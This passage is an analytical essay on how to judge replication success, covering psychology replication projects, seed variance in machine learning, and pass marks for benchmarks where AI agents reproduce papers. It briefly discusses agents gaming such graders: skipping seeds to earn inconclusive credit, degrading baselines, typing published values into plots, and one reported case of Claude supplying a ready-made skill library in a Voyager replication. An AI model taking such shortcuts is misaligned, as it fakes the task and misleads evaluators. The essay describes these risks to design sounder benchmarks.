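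They also simulated 100 perfect repetitions of the project, using 73 of the studies and assuming that every original effect was exactly right. The share of significant replications ranged from 66% to 89%, so 100% was not a sensible expectation. But the project's actual figure was 36%, which is too low for sampling error alone to explain.

The prediction intervals justify less optimism than Leek and colleagues drew from them. If the studies differed only by sampling error, about two of the 92 replications should have fallen below their intervals, but 20 did. Many of the 70 that fell within their intervals did so because the original study was too imprecise to rule out much, and some even had effects in the opposite direction from the original. Leek and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that settling whether a study replicates takes several independent attempts. The 76% is best read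 as the share of replications that didn't clearly contradict the original, which is a weaker result than confirming it.

### Thirteen criteria and 164 papers

The largest comparison of criteria so far comes from a research programme called SCORE. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it to find out whether people or machines can predict which findings will hold up. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE involved 865 researchers and drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences.

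In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Some teams collected new data, and others found existing data that the original researchers hadn't used. Independent reviewers checked the plans in advance, and the teams registered them publicly. The sample of papers started out random, but a paper stayed in only if a team was willing and able to attempt the replication.

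The teams replicated 55% of the claims, meaning they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The rate was 49% when each paper counted once, regardless of how many of its claims were tested. In about 10% of papers, the replication was significant in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

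Tyner and colleagues then applied 13 criteria, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. This table shows the rates for the criteria already explained, alongside the earlier psychology results and each criterion's result for the invented pair. The psychology figure for the prediction interval comes from Leek and colleagues.

| Rule | Invented pair | Psychology, 2015 | SCORE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
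| Original inside the replication's interval | Fails | 47% | 29% |
| Replication inside the original's interval | Barely passes | – | 39% |
| Significant in the same direction | Fails | 36% | 49% |
| Replication Bayes factor above 1 | Fails | – | 50% |
| Replication inside the prediction interval | Passes | 76% | 51% |
| Small telescopes | Not shown to be undetectable | – | 69% |
| Pooled estimate significant | Passes | 68% | 75% |

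Replications did better on the confidence interval rule than on the significance rule in the psychology project, but much worse in SCORE. Sample size probably explains some of this difference. SCORE's replications had a median of 545 participants or other units, against 206 in the originals. Larger samples make significance easier to reach, but they also make intervals narrower, so a moderate drop in the effect is enough to fail the interval rule. The projects also covered different fields, so sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

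The pooled estimate has the highest rate because it reuses the original evidence, and Tyner and colleagues had selected only originals with positive results. They consider it useful only when they can safely assume that publication bias isn't a problem. Small telescopes comes next, which makes sense if inconclusive replications count as successes. The interval rules have some of the lowest rates. A replication can fail them by finding an effect that is either too large or too small, although most of SCORE's replications found smaller effects than the originals.

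Most of the other criteria are variations on these. One requires an ordinary Bayes factor of more than 10 in favour of an effect. The invented replication would fall well short of that, since even the best-fitting alternative explains its data only about five times as well as an effect of zero does. Another requires the one-sided p-values of the two studies to add up to less than 0.035, and the invented pair's sum is almost exactly 0.035. The correspondence test checks both whether two effects differ and whether they are close enough to be equivalent. Tyner and colleagues left out indeterminate results for this test, which left only 108 papers, and they would very likely have left out the invented pair.

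The replication teams also gave their own opinions on whether the finding had replicated. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.98 with the significance test, so asking them added very little, at least in this case. A grader with no fixed rule may well rely on significance too.

Even in a project as careful as SCORE, the significance rate doesn't reliably measure the share of findings that are true. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect, but most of the original effects were too large. A study of 545 people has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the median effect in the replications. Vu (2023) shows that, because of how replicators usually set power, we should expect replication rates to fall short of their targets. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a published finding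 with p = 0.05 has only a 10% to 25% chance of being significant again in a replication of the same size, depending on the field. They attribute this more to low power in the original studies than to publication bias.

### Disagreements about statistics and disagreements about the question

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to imagine that both studies in the invented pair had a million participants, leaving almost no sampling error, and still found correlations of 0.40 and 0.15. Nobody could then argue about power or about how wide the intervals should be. The replication would still pass on significance, the pooled estimate and small telescopes, and it would fail every rule that compares the two effects. People who still disagreed about the verdict would be disagreeing about whether a replication has to find an effect of the same size or only one in the same direction.

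In this example, the replication Bayes factor would favour zero by an enormous margin, although a correlation of 0.15 in a million people is certainly not zero. The factor compares only two explanations, and 0.15 is closer to zero than to 0.40. When the published effect is real but heavily inflated, both explanations are wrong, and the factor only measures which one fits the data better.

The argument over 95%, 78.5% and 65.5% was mostly about statistics. The 95% figure was a mistake that anyone can check with a formula. More data could settle whether 65.5% is a fair allowance for differences between laboratories. Treating the original study's estimate as exact is also a statistical choice, and usually a bad one, because the prediction interval serves the same purpose without that assumption.

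Psychology's replication rate is 36%, 47% or 68% depending on the measure, and more data wouldn't settle which is the real one. Significance is a reasonable rule for someone who wants to know whether an effect exists. Someone who plans to rely on the effect's size needs to compare effect sizes, and someone who wants the best current estimate should pool the studies, with some correction for publication bias. Heyard and colleagues likewise conclude that each of their 50 measures is suited to a distinct question. They cite a simulation that compared several measures under different amounts of publication bias, in which none was clearly best.

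Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, give an example of two pairs of studies that differ in agreement but provide similar evidence for an effect. In the first pair, a precise study finds a large effect and a noisy one finds almost nothing. In the second, two noisy studies find similar, moderate effects. Only the second pair looks like a successful replication, but combining the evidence within each pair gives almost the same probability that the underlying effect is big enough to matter (81% and 80%). Alongi et al. recommend choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter in practice, then reporting the probability that the true effect exceeds it, rather than a pass or fail. They also point out that two studies can agree because both contain the same error, which comparing their results would not reveal.

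Other parts of SCORE show that whether a result holds up depends on the question asked, even when there are no new data. For each of 100 papers, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the original data in whatever way they thought best. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow tolerance of the original effect, 57% came within a tolerance four times as wide, and 74% led to the same conclusion as the original. When researchers instead tried to repeat the original analysis on the same data, which is closer to what an agent does in a rerun, they matched the published result precisely for 54% of 143 papers and at least approximately for 74%.

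Builders of replication benchmarks must also decide whether an agent's result must match a published value or beat a rival method, as RECLAIM's builders did for each target. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy for its method and 70% for the best rival, and an agent gets 76% and 66%. The agent has reproduced the method's 10-point lead, but it may fail a test of whether it reached 80%. If the paper's central claim is that its method is better, the lead is the right thing to test.

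Some of the rules also suit replication projects better than benchmarks, because a benchmark is meant to measure the agent. Pooling would give the agent credit for evidence from the original paper. Rules that imprecise replications pass easily are also risky, because an agent that decides how many runs to do could pass more easily by doing fewer. The prediction interval has this weakness too, but builders can limit it by fixing the number of runs and calculating the interval before the agent starts.

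## Setting the pass mark for a machine learning result

A prediction interval requires an estimate of how much results vary. A psychologist comparing two correlations can calculate that estimate from the sample sizes alone. In machine learning, the relevant sample is usually a few training runs, and many papers report one number without saying how much the runs differed. Benchmark builders therefore have to measure the variation themselves, estimate it from similar work, or guess at a tolerance.

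### Where the spread comes from

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the spread on five tasks, including image classification and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They changed one source of randomness at a time, such as the sample of data, the model's starting weights or the order of the training examples, and trained 200 models for each source while holding everything else fixed. They also repeated the search for good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) 20 times with each of three search methods.

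The sample of data mattered most. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights. The total spread was about as large as the typical improvement of one published method over the previous best. A researcher who varies only the starting weights will therefore underestimate the uncertainty, and running more seeds doesn't fix this. If $V$ is the variance of a single run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs that share the same fixed choices, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

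$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The second term doesn't shrink as $k$ grows. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of runs can beat two independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, many runs were, at best, about as good as two independent ones. Randomizing everything except the hyperparameter search did much better, and 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for every run.

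A benchmark doesn't have to allow for all of this variation. If the agent uses the same public test set as the paper, the choice of test examples affects both results in much the same way. But if the authors split their data at random without releasing the split, the agent's test set will differ from theirs. With 1,000 test examples and an accuracy of 70%, the random choice of examples alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the agent also has to tune the method, as with SharpZO, the hyperparameter search adds more variation.

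An agent that evaluates released weights does no training, so most of the variation disappears. RECLAIM's results fit this pattern. Salunkhe and colleagues found that 18% of attempts in the Run tier ran the right pipeline but got a result outside the tolerance, compared with 28% in the Retrain tier. The experiments in the two tiers differ in other ways too, so training noise may explain only part of the gap.

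Recent work suggests that the spread of results between runs varies too much across settings for builders to safely reuse a figure from another setting. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a language model with only the seed changed. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implies, because that error bar covers only the choice of test questions. Bouthillier and colleagues had found that the sample of data caused more variation than the starting weights, but they used smaller models and resampled the training data as well.

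In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the spread can be much larger. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on small grid-world puzzles. Detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points with 80% power would take 43 seeds, which implies that the gap varies by about 11 points from seed to seed. Evaluating each trained model three more times would reduce the number of seeds needed only to 36, because most of the variation is between trained models.

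### The kinds of pass mark

RECLAIM uses five kinds of pass mark for its 100 papers. For 62 papers, the agent's number must be close to the published one (a point estimate). For 21, the method must beat a baseline (a direction). Another 14 have a threshold to clear, such as more than 80% on a set of 500 maths problems. Of the remaining three, one specifies the size of an improvement, one gives a range, and one has no kind recorded.

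For point estimates, RECLAIM's judge uses the paper's own tolerance if there is one, and otherwise allows 5% of the published value in either direction. AutoExperiment (Kim et al.) also uses 5%. A fixed rule prevents the judge from relaxing the tolerance for a sympathetic case. The judge must also note whether the result depends on the random seed, but this note never changes the score.

A tolerance of 5% of the published value is much stricter for some metrics than for others. One RECLAIM target is an average precision of 98.89 out of 100. A result of 94.0 passes, although its shortfall from a perfect score is more than five times the published one. For TTPL, the route-finding method, the target is routes 3.25% longer than the best ones, so the agent's result must be between 3.09% and 3.41%. If the same target were expressed as a route length of 1.0325 times the best, the upper limit would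 be about 1.084, and routes 8% too long would pass. For another target, the published value is approximately zero, so a 5% tolerance leaves almost no margin.

Some papers do report a spread, but it isn't clear how the judge should use it. One RECLAIM target is an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33, and the rubric doesn't specify whether ±0.33 counts as the paper's own tolerance. If it does, and it is a standard deviation across seeds, about a third of faithful single runs will fail. If it doesn't count, the tolerance becomes ±4.7 points, about 14 times as wide.

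A target labelled as a direction needs no tolerance, because any lead over the baseline passes. In the rubric's example, 41% passes against a baseline of 40%. This can be too generous when the paper's claim is about the size of the lead. For example, the builders labelled a 100-fold speedup as a direction, so a method that is barely faster would pass if the judge took the label literally. They labelled three smaller speedups, of between 1.2 and 2.6 times, as point estimates, which get the 5% tolerance.

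Speedups are easier to measure than accuracy gains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the reinforcement learning stage of training language models, treats a speedup from a single seed as defensible if the researcher repeated the timing over several batches. It rejects a two-point accuracy gain from a single seed because accuracy could easily vary by more than that between seeds.

### One invented result under several rules

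Suppose a paper reports that a method scores 70.0 and its baseline scores 68.0. Suppose also that these are the true averages across seeds, and that both scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An agent that replicates the experiment faithfully but trains the method only once will get a score from a bell curve centred on 70.0.

A tolerance of 1% allows scores from 69.3 to 70.7. Each limit is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 standard deviations from the mean, so about 38% of faithful runs fail. The 5% tolerance allows scores from 66.5 to 73.5, and practically every faithful run passes. But the baseline's score of 68.0 also passes, so an agent could succeed even if it ran the baseline by mistake or implemented the method in a way that removed its whole advantage.

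This table shows how likely a faithful attempt is to pass under each rule, and how likely an attempt is to pass when the method is really no better than the baseline. The last two rules also require one run of the baseline.

| Pass mark | Faithful attempt | No real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of 70.0 | 62% | 5% |
| Within 5% of 70.0 | over 99% | 97% |
| At least 70.0 | 50% | 1% |
| At least 69.0 | 89% | 11% |
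| Higher than the baseline run | 96% | 50% |
| Lead within 5% of 2.0 points | 7% | 1% |

With one run, the threshold of 69.0, halfway between the two published scores, does best here. If the agent averages five seeds, both of that threshold's error rates fall from 11% to about 0.3%. A threshold at the published value fails half of all faithful attempts, regardless of the number of seeds. RECLAIM sets some thresholds below the published value and others at it. A replication of TabDPT has to reach 0.92 on one measure where the paper reports 0.933, while another target is a success rate of 100%, which no result can exceed.

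In the last row, a percentage tolerance applies to an improvement. Five percent of a two-point lead is 0.1 points, far less than the noise. RECLAIM's rubric allows this tolerance for claims about the size of a gain, though RECLAIM labels only one of its targets as such a claim.

All these figures assume that 70.0 is the method's true average, but papers sometimes report the best seed instead. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if 70.0 was the best of five, the true average is probably about 69.1. A single faithful run would then miss the 1% tolerance about 63% of the time. It would reach the published score one time in six, because the new run and the original five are all equally likely to be the best.

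Reporting the best seed is one possible reason why replications come out worse than the original more often than better. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Belz and colleagues that found this pattern in language research even when the replications used the same conditions. Selecting the best hyperparameters or the best dataset could also cause it.

### Intervals from repeated runs

Builders can avoid relying on the published number by making reference runs, which are their own replications in the benchmark's environment. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, took this approach. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted an agent's answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval calculated from the three results. For $n$ reference runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard interval for one new run is

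$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for having estimated the spread from only $n$ runs. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten.

If three reference runs of the invented method had a mean of 70.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval would run from 66.0 to 74.0. This is even wider than the 5% tolerance, and it includes the baseline's score of 68.0. With the same mean and standard deviation, ten runs would give an interval of 68.1 to 71.9, and nine is the fewest that would exclude the baseline.

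However, a single run of the baseline also varies, and about 45% of such runs would score at least 68.1 and pass. More reference runs would reduce this share, but even if the builders knew the mean and spread exactly, the interval would start at 68.4 and about 29% of baseline runs would still pass. To reduce the share further, the agent has to run more seeds or run the baseline as well.

Three runs also give a very unreliable estimate of the spread. If the true standard deviation is 0.8, the half-width of the interval will be under 1.3 points in 10% of cases and over 6.0 points in another 10%. The difficulty of the task then depends heavily on chance variation in the reference runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses six runs to estimate how many seeds speech models require, and describes those estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Its estimate for one fairness measure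 fell from five seeds to one when the amount of training speech roughly doubled.

This weakness does little harm in CORE-Bench, because Siegel and colleagues deliberately chose papers whose results vary little, and only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the other questions, three identical results give an interval of zero width, so the grader has to allow for rounding. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe a two-step check in which a difference larger than floating-point error leads to two more runs and a comparison with the prediction interval. Of the 56 failures they traced on a corrected version of the benchmark, only 2 came from precision or rounding, while 18 came from computing the wrong quantity.

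CORE-Bench's success is therefore little evidence that three reference runs are enough for a benchmark in which agents train models. Its method suits RECLAIM's Run tier better. For targets like TabDPT and CQ-DINO, where an agent evaluating the released model got almost exactly the published values, a 5% tolerance is much looser than necessary, unless the model generates its answers with some randomness.

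Reference runs would also help explain the 76 RECLAIM attempts that did everything properly but still missed. Seed noise almost never causes a miss of more than 5% for an ordinary accuracy result with a spread of about a point, but it often would for a reinforcement learning result with a spread of 11 points.

### Testing the lead

Suppose the agent trains the method and the baseline with five seeds each. The standard error of the measured lead is $0.8\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.51 points, and the 95% confidence interval is the lead plus or minus 1.17 points. If the agent measures a lead of 2.0 points, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2, which supports the claim that the method is better.

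If the measured lead is 1.0, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2. The method might have no advantage, or the full advantage the paper reports. A rule that accepts any positive lead would pass this attempt, and a rule that requires statistical significance would fail it, though the data don't justify either conclusion.

Best-seed reporting could easily produce this situation. If the paper reported the best of five seeds for both methods, the two exaggerations roughly cancel and the true lead is still about 2.0. If it did so only for its own method, perhaps copying the baseline's average from an earlier paper, the true lead is about 1.1, and an agent running five seeds per method would find a significant lead less than half the time.

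With more seeds, such as ten per method, a lead of 1.0 would have an interval from about 0.2 to 1.8, so the lead would be real but smaller than reported. As in the psychology disputes, whether this counts as a replication depends on whether the builders are testing for any lead or for one as large as reported.

Pairing can also narrow the interval. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both methods on the same data splits and with the same seeds, so that a lucky split helps both. If this gives the paired scores a correlation of 0.5, five pairs with a mean lead of 1.0 have an interval from just above zero to just under 2.0. With so few runs, pairing can widen the interval when the methods are too different for it to help, although Bouthillier and colleagues say it does no harm in that case. A paired test has less information about the spread, and if the scores turn out to be uncorrelated,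 the interval is about −0.4 to 2.4.

With only one run of each method, the two scores need to differ by 2.77 standard deviations before the gap exceeds what seed noise would normally produce. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* applies this rule to speech models. Here the threshold is 2.2 points, so if the original paper's 2.0-point lead came from one run of each method, the paper did not establish that lead either.

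Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often common ways of comparing two methods go wrong. One common way is to run each method once and require a lead of about two standard deviations, roughly the size of a typical published improvement. This accepted about 10% of improvements that weren't real and missed about 75% of real improvements large enough to matter. Averaging 50 runs and requiring the same lead cut false acceptances to under 5%, but missed about 90% of the meaningful improvements.

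The second result seems odd because the averages are far more precise. But an improvement counted as meaningful only if the better method would win at least 75% of single-run comparisons. That requires a true lead of just under one standard deviation, and many of the improvements were smaller. More precise measurements made those improvements more certain to fail, so benchmark builders can't correct a badly chosen pass mark by requiring more runs.

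"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" proposes a test that estimates the probability that one method outperforms another, with a confidence interval. The method passes if the whole interval is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. The test kept false acceptances near 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. The paper recommends running each method 29 times, which is practical for small models but not for most of the experiments in RECLAIM.

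### Whether to allow an inconclusive verdict

The obvious way to handle a lead of 1.0 is to add a third verdict besides pass and fail. Bouthillier and colleagues already do this, saying that no conclusion should be drawn if the lower end of their interval is at or below 50%. Gundersen and colleagues recorded "no result" separately from failure when an attempt produced nothing to compare.

In the invented case, a builder could say that an attempt supports the paper if the interval for the lead is entirely above zero, contradicts it if the interval includes zero but not 2.0, and is inconclusive if the interval includes both. With five seeds per method, only leads between about 0.8 and 1.2 are inconclusive. With three seeds, the inconclusive range is 0.2 to 1.8, and if the true lead is two points, a faithful attempt falls in that range about a third of the time. Scoring all of those attempts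 as failures would penalize the agent for its small sample.

The main objection is that an agent can benefit from doing less work, as it can under other rules that are lenient towards imprecise results. Suppose an agent gets the method wrong, trains each arm once and finds no lead. If the grader uses the known spread of 0.8, the interval runs from −2.2 to 2.2 and still includes the published lead. If the builders leave inconclusive attempts out of the success rate, the agent does better by stopping early than by running enough seeds to expose its mistake.

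A third verdict of "inconclusive" also makes results harder to compare. An agent with 40% successes and 10% inconclusive attempts may or may not be better than one with 35% successes and 30% inconclusive attempts. The verdict is less useful for ranking agents than for judging papers, because if reference runs have already shown that the result is attainable, nobody needs the agent's attempt to settle whether the paper is right.

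On balance the third verdict seems worth having, as long as the builders, not the agent, choose the number of seeds. An attempt that skips the required runs should count as a failure. One that completes them but still falls between the two hypotheses should be reported as inconclusive and kept in the denominator of the success rate, so that an agent can't raise its score with inconclusive results. If many faithful attempts at one paper are inconclusive, the builders have probably allowed too few seeds or chosen a claim with too small a lead.

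### Checking both numbers

If only the lead is tested, an agent can pass by training the baseline badly. Suppose it gets 70.0 for the method and 66.0 for the baseline. The four-point lead passes, but 66.0 is 2.5 standard deviations below the baseline's true average of 68.0. RECLAIM's judge is supposed to check that the agent really ran the baseline and didn't degrade it. A numerical check on the baseline score could also help, if it is strict enough. A 5% tolerance around 68.0 would accept 66.0, while the interval from ten reference runs of the baseline, 66.1 to 69.9, would narrowly reject it.

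Testing only the absolute score has the opposite problem, since an agent can reproduce the lead exactly and still fail. When the verdict depends on the lead, builders can still check the two absolute scores for signs of other problems. If a paper reports a measurement without comparing it to anything, the benchmark can test only the absolute score.

The extra runs are feasible for some papers. RECLAIM's builders estimate that about 30 of its 100 targets could each be run ten times within the smallest budget, 8 GPU-hours. That would allow five seeds of the method and five of a baseline that needs similar compute.

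Reference runs cost more, but the builders pay for them once and can use them for every agent. Running all 100 targets once should take about 1,154 GPU-hours. Ten runs of each would take about 11,500 hours, or $23,000 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, compared with the $4,835 they spent on all their agents' attempts. Many targets only evaluate released weights and would need far fewer than ten runs. The bigger obstacle is the time people need to get each experiment working first, which is why Salunkhe and colleagues didn't attempt it.

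For the most expensive targets, there may be only enough money to run each method once. The benchmark's builders can then look for a claim in the paper where one method beats another by several times the likely seed noise, even if a cheaper experiment also supports the central finding.

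## How closely an attempt must follow the original

A pass mark applies only to the agent's number, and an agent can get the right number from the wrong experiment. For example, an agent could probably reach SharpZO's published 79.42% with backpropagation, which the method is designed to avoid. Builders therefore need a rule about fidelity, which is how closely an attempt's procedure follows the original's in the respects that matter to the claim. Psychologists have argued for years about which respects matter.

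### Repeating the procedure or testing the idea

In a direct replication, researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can with new data. In a conceptual replication, they test the same hypothesis by other methods. If a study found that poor sleep harms memory for lists of words, a direct replication would use the same lists, and a conceptual one might test memory for faces instead.

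Direct and conceptual replications each have a well-known weakness. A result that survives a direct replication may still hold only in that one situation, a complaint that *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* discusses. When a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the original can blame the new method. Even calling a replication direct takes some judgment, since no study repeats everything. Running a study at 3 pm instead of 2 pm repeats it exactly only if the time of day doesn't matter.

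Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, propose dropping procedure from the definition of replication. They count a study as a replication if any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim, meaning that a result that agrees with the claim must increase confidence in it and one that disagrees must reduce confidence. They ask whether a team repeating an American study with Tagalog speakers in the Philippines would have to keep the materials in English. Keeping them in English would follow the original procedure more closely but would probably test the claim less well.

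Many conceptual replications don't meet this definition, because researchers count a success as support but treat a failure as, at most, a limit on where the effect appears. Nosek and Errington call such studies generalizability tests. When theory is weak, they still expect most replicators to stay close to the original methods, because nobody knows which changes are harmless.

The main difficulty with the definition is knowing which details will matter. Twardy (2020), in *What is a replication*, likes the move away from procedure but points out that this is hard in psychology. Nosek and Errington concede that people will disagree about whether a study qualifies, and that someone who has already seen a failure can dismiss it as not a real replication. They want researchers to commit in advance to what counts, but a real problem is sometimes discovered only later. For example, Otto Loewi showed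 with frogs that nerves release a chemical, but attempts to repeat the experiment failed when researchers used summer frogs, whose hearts made the effect much harder to see. In hindsight, those attempts were not fair tests of the claim.

Philosophers also disagree about the categories. Machery (2019), in *What is a replication?*, argues that the notion of conceptual replication is confused and that the dispute over which kind is better should be dissolved. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, replies that the distinction is meaningful and that Machery's alternative is a misleading change of terms. Benchmark builders mostly don't need to settle this dispute. The useful part of Nosek and Errington's definition is the question of whether, after any given departure from the original, a failure would still be evidence about the claim.

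### The dispute over endorsement

Besides their statistical argument, Gilbert and colleagues argued that many of the 2015 psychology replications had departed too far from the originals. In one of their six examples, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. In another, the original researchers had mailed a charity appeal to Koreans, and the replicators sent 771,408 emails to people around the world, almost none of whom responded in any experimental condition.

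Before each replication, the project had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the plan, and they endorsed 69% of the plans. Gilbert and colleagues used these answers to estimate the effect of such departures. By their count, 59.7% of the endorsed replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the others. They acknowledged that endorsement is an imperfect measure, partly because authors who suspected that their finding was weak might have withheld their endorsement. But they concluded that poor fidelity had biased the project towards failure.

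Anderson and colleagues replied that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six departures, and that a fourth study, on racial bias, had replicated successfully despite being run in Italy instead of America. They also noted that the group without endorsements included 18 cases in which the original authors never responded and only 11 in which they raised concerns. The lack of a response is weak evidence that a protocol was bad. The project's ratings of how similar each replication was to its original had almost no correlation with success (0.015).

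Gilbert and colleagues answered that the replicators had rated their own work. The honeymoon team called its study "extremely similar" to the original. Another team showed students in Amsterdam a video of Stanford students discussing Stanford's admissions policies, and rated this "virtually identical" to showing it at Stanford. That team also ran a version in Massachusetts with the references to Stanford edited out, which came close to the original result (p = 0.078), but the project counted only the Amsterdam version.

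Neither measure can settle the argument. Original authors may object to a plan because they doubt their own result, and replicators have a reason to rate their own work as faithful. Anderson and colleagues suggested correcting the disputed protocols and running the studies again, which is a better test.

### Many Labs 5

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) retested 10 of the 11 studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the 2015 project's protocols. Only one of the 11 had produced a significant result in that project. For each retested study, the researchers revised the protocol to address the concerns and sent it to expert reviewers, including the original authors where they were willing. They kept revising until the journal's editor accepted the plan, and only then collected data.

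The researchers also reran the 2015 protocol as a control. Success with both versions would have suggested that the 2015 replications failed because their samples were too small, while success with only the revised version would have supported Gilbert and colleagues' explanation. The project included 13,955 people at 59 sites, and in half of the studies, people at the same site were randomly assigned to one of the two protocols.

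Four of Gilbert and colleagues' six examples were retested. This table gives their correlations, the correlation for the Stanford video, and the median for all ten studies.

| Study and main revision | Original | 2015 replication | 2015 protocol again | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeymoon story, replaced by one about losing a shared flat | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Racial bias, moved from Italy back to the US | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
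| Being called on by a professor, with students instead of online workers | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Children finding targets, with younger children and a larger screen | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Stanford video, with an introduction to affirmative action | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Median of all ten studies | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The revisions made almost no difference on average. Ebersole and colleagues estimated that they raised the correlation by 0.002 in one analysis and 0.014 in another, and neither 95% interval went above 0.05. The original effects were on average 0.27 larger than those in the 2015 replications, so the flaws that reviewers could identify explain very little of the gap.

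The honeymoon study is the strongest evidence for Gilbert and colleagues' argument. Its revised protocol produced a significant effect, which was also significantly larger than the 2015 protocol's (p = 0.012). But with ten such comparisons, there is about an 11% chance of at least one p-value that low even if no revision helped, and the effect was still only a third the size of the original. The racial bias study did worse with the American participants the critics had wanted.

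Many Labs 5 is strong evidence that departures from the original protocols weren't the main reason these ten studies failed to replicate, but much weaker evidence that fidelity is unimportant in general. If an original finding was false or very small, even a perfect protocol couldn't have recovered it, so these studies were poorly suited to measuring how much a bad protocol can obscure a real, sizable effect.

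### Procedure, scale and outcome

A replication of a machine learning experiment can be faithful to the original's procedure, scale or outcome. It follows the procedure if it uses the paper's method, type of data, comparison and metric. It matches the scale if it keeps the model size, amount of data, training length and number of tasks or seeds. It matches the outcome if it gets a similar number or curve. An agent can match the outcome exactly without following any of the procedure, for example by typing the published values into a plotting script.

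Replica has a limit of an hour on one-seventh of a GPU, which is too little for many of the original experiments. Falck and colleagues, who built it, therefore instruct the agent to run the most faithful smaller version that will fit, perhaps with a smaller model or fewer training steps, and to explain in writing what it reduced and why. The agent loses marks for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted. It must write the paper's central new method itself but may use existing libraries for everything else.

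A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric describes the paper's claim and not the exact values. The judge then scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria: resemblance to the figure, support for the claim, whether the experiment implements what the paper describes, use of the available compute, and scientific integrity. The final score is their average. An attempt that runs the wrong experiment therefore directly loses at most a fifth of the marks, although it would usually score lower on support for the claim as well.

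One of these rubrics is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, networks with a memory cell controlled by three gates. The paper claims that "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the memory cell, help the network learn precise timing with less training. The rubric allows an agent to use fewer seeds and fewer time intervals, but not to switch to an unrelated task, such as recognising digits, or leave out the ordinary LSTM. An agent that connects the peepholes to only two of the gates gets about half marks for implementation, because it would be measuring a different effect.

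Falck and colleagues also examined attempts by hand, choosing those where Faraday, the agent they had trained, beat Claude and Codex by the most. These cases show what poor fidelity looks like, though not how often each agent goes wrong. One figure comes from Voyager, an agent that learns skills while exploring a game. The figure tests whether those skills help with new tasks. Claude gave its agent a ready-made library that included skills for solving the new tasks. Because the agent hadn't learned these skills itself, the resulting plot couldn't show whether learned skills transfer.

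Scale can also be part of the claim. Another Replica figure supports the claim that language models with more than about a billion parameters learn to use outside tools well. An agent that tested only smaller models to save time would leave out the models that show the effect.

Falck and colleagues tried to teach Codex to make these choices by having Claude rewrite Codex's instructions over 24 rounds. The final version includes the sensible rule that Codex should preserve the property the figure tests and save time by reducing breadth, with fewer games, data points or seeds. Stating the rule evidently wasn't enough, since the new instructions didn't meaningfully improve Codex's scores.

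Many of these scaled-down experiments are not replications by Nosek and Errington's definition. If a small model trained for 40 minutes shows the effect, that gives the paper some support, but few people would doubt the paper if it doesn't. Falck and colleagues explicitly don't treat Faraday's failures as evidence against the original research. This limitation does little harm when the purpose is to train or compare agents, but it means that a failed Replica task shouldn't count as a failed check of the literature.

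### When a different model still counts

Many papers in the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge use commercial language models that participants would have to pay for. The rules therefore let participants substitute an open model of a similar class if the model itself wasn't the paper's contribution (Hugging Face, 2026). Participants had to record which model replaced which, why the two were comparable, and how the change might affect the result. With that record, the attempt still counted as a full reproduction.

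Participants got the lesser label "toy" if they reduced the scale or scope, for example by using a subset of the data, a proxy task, or a model far below the original's class. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, allows toy experiments only when the full experiment is unavailable or infeasible, and requires the agent to explain why.

A full reproduction of a claim earned two points, and a toy reproduction earned one. A full falsification also earned two, but the rules list no points for a toy experiment that contradicts the paper. This omission fits Nosek and Errington's reasoning, since a failure at toy scale is weak evidence against the claim.

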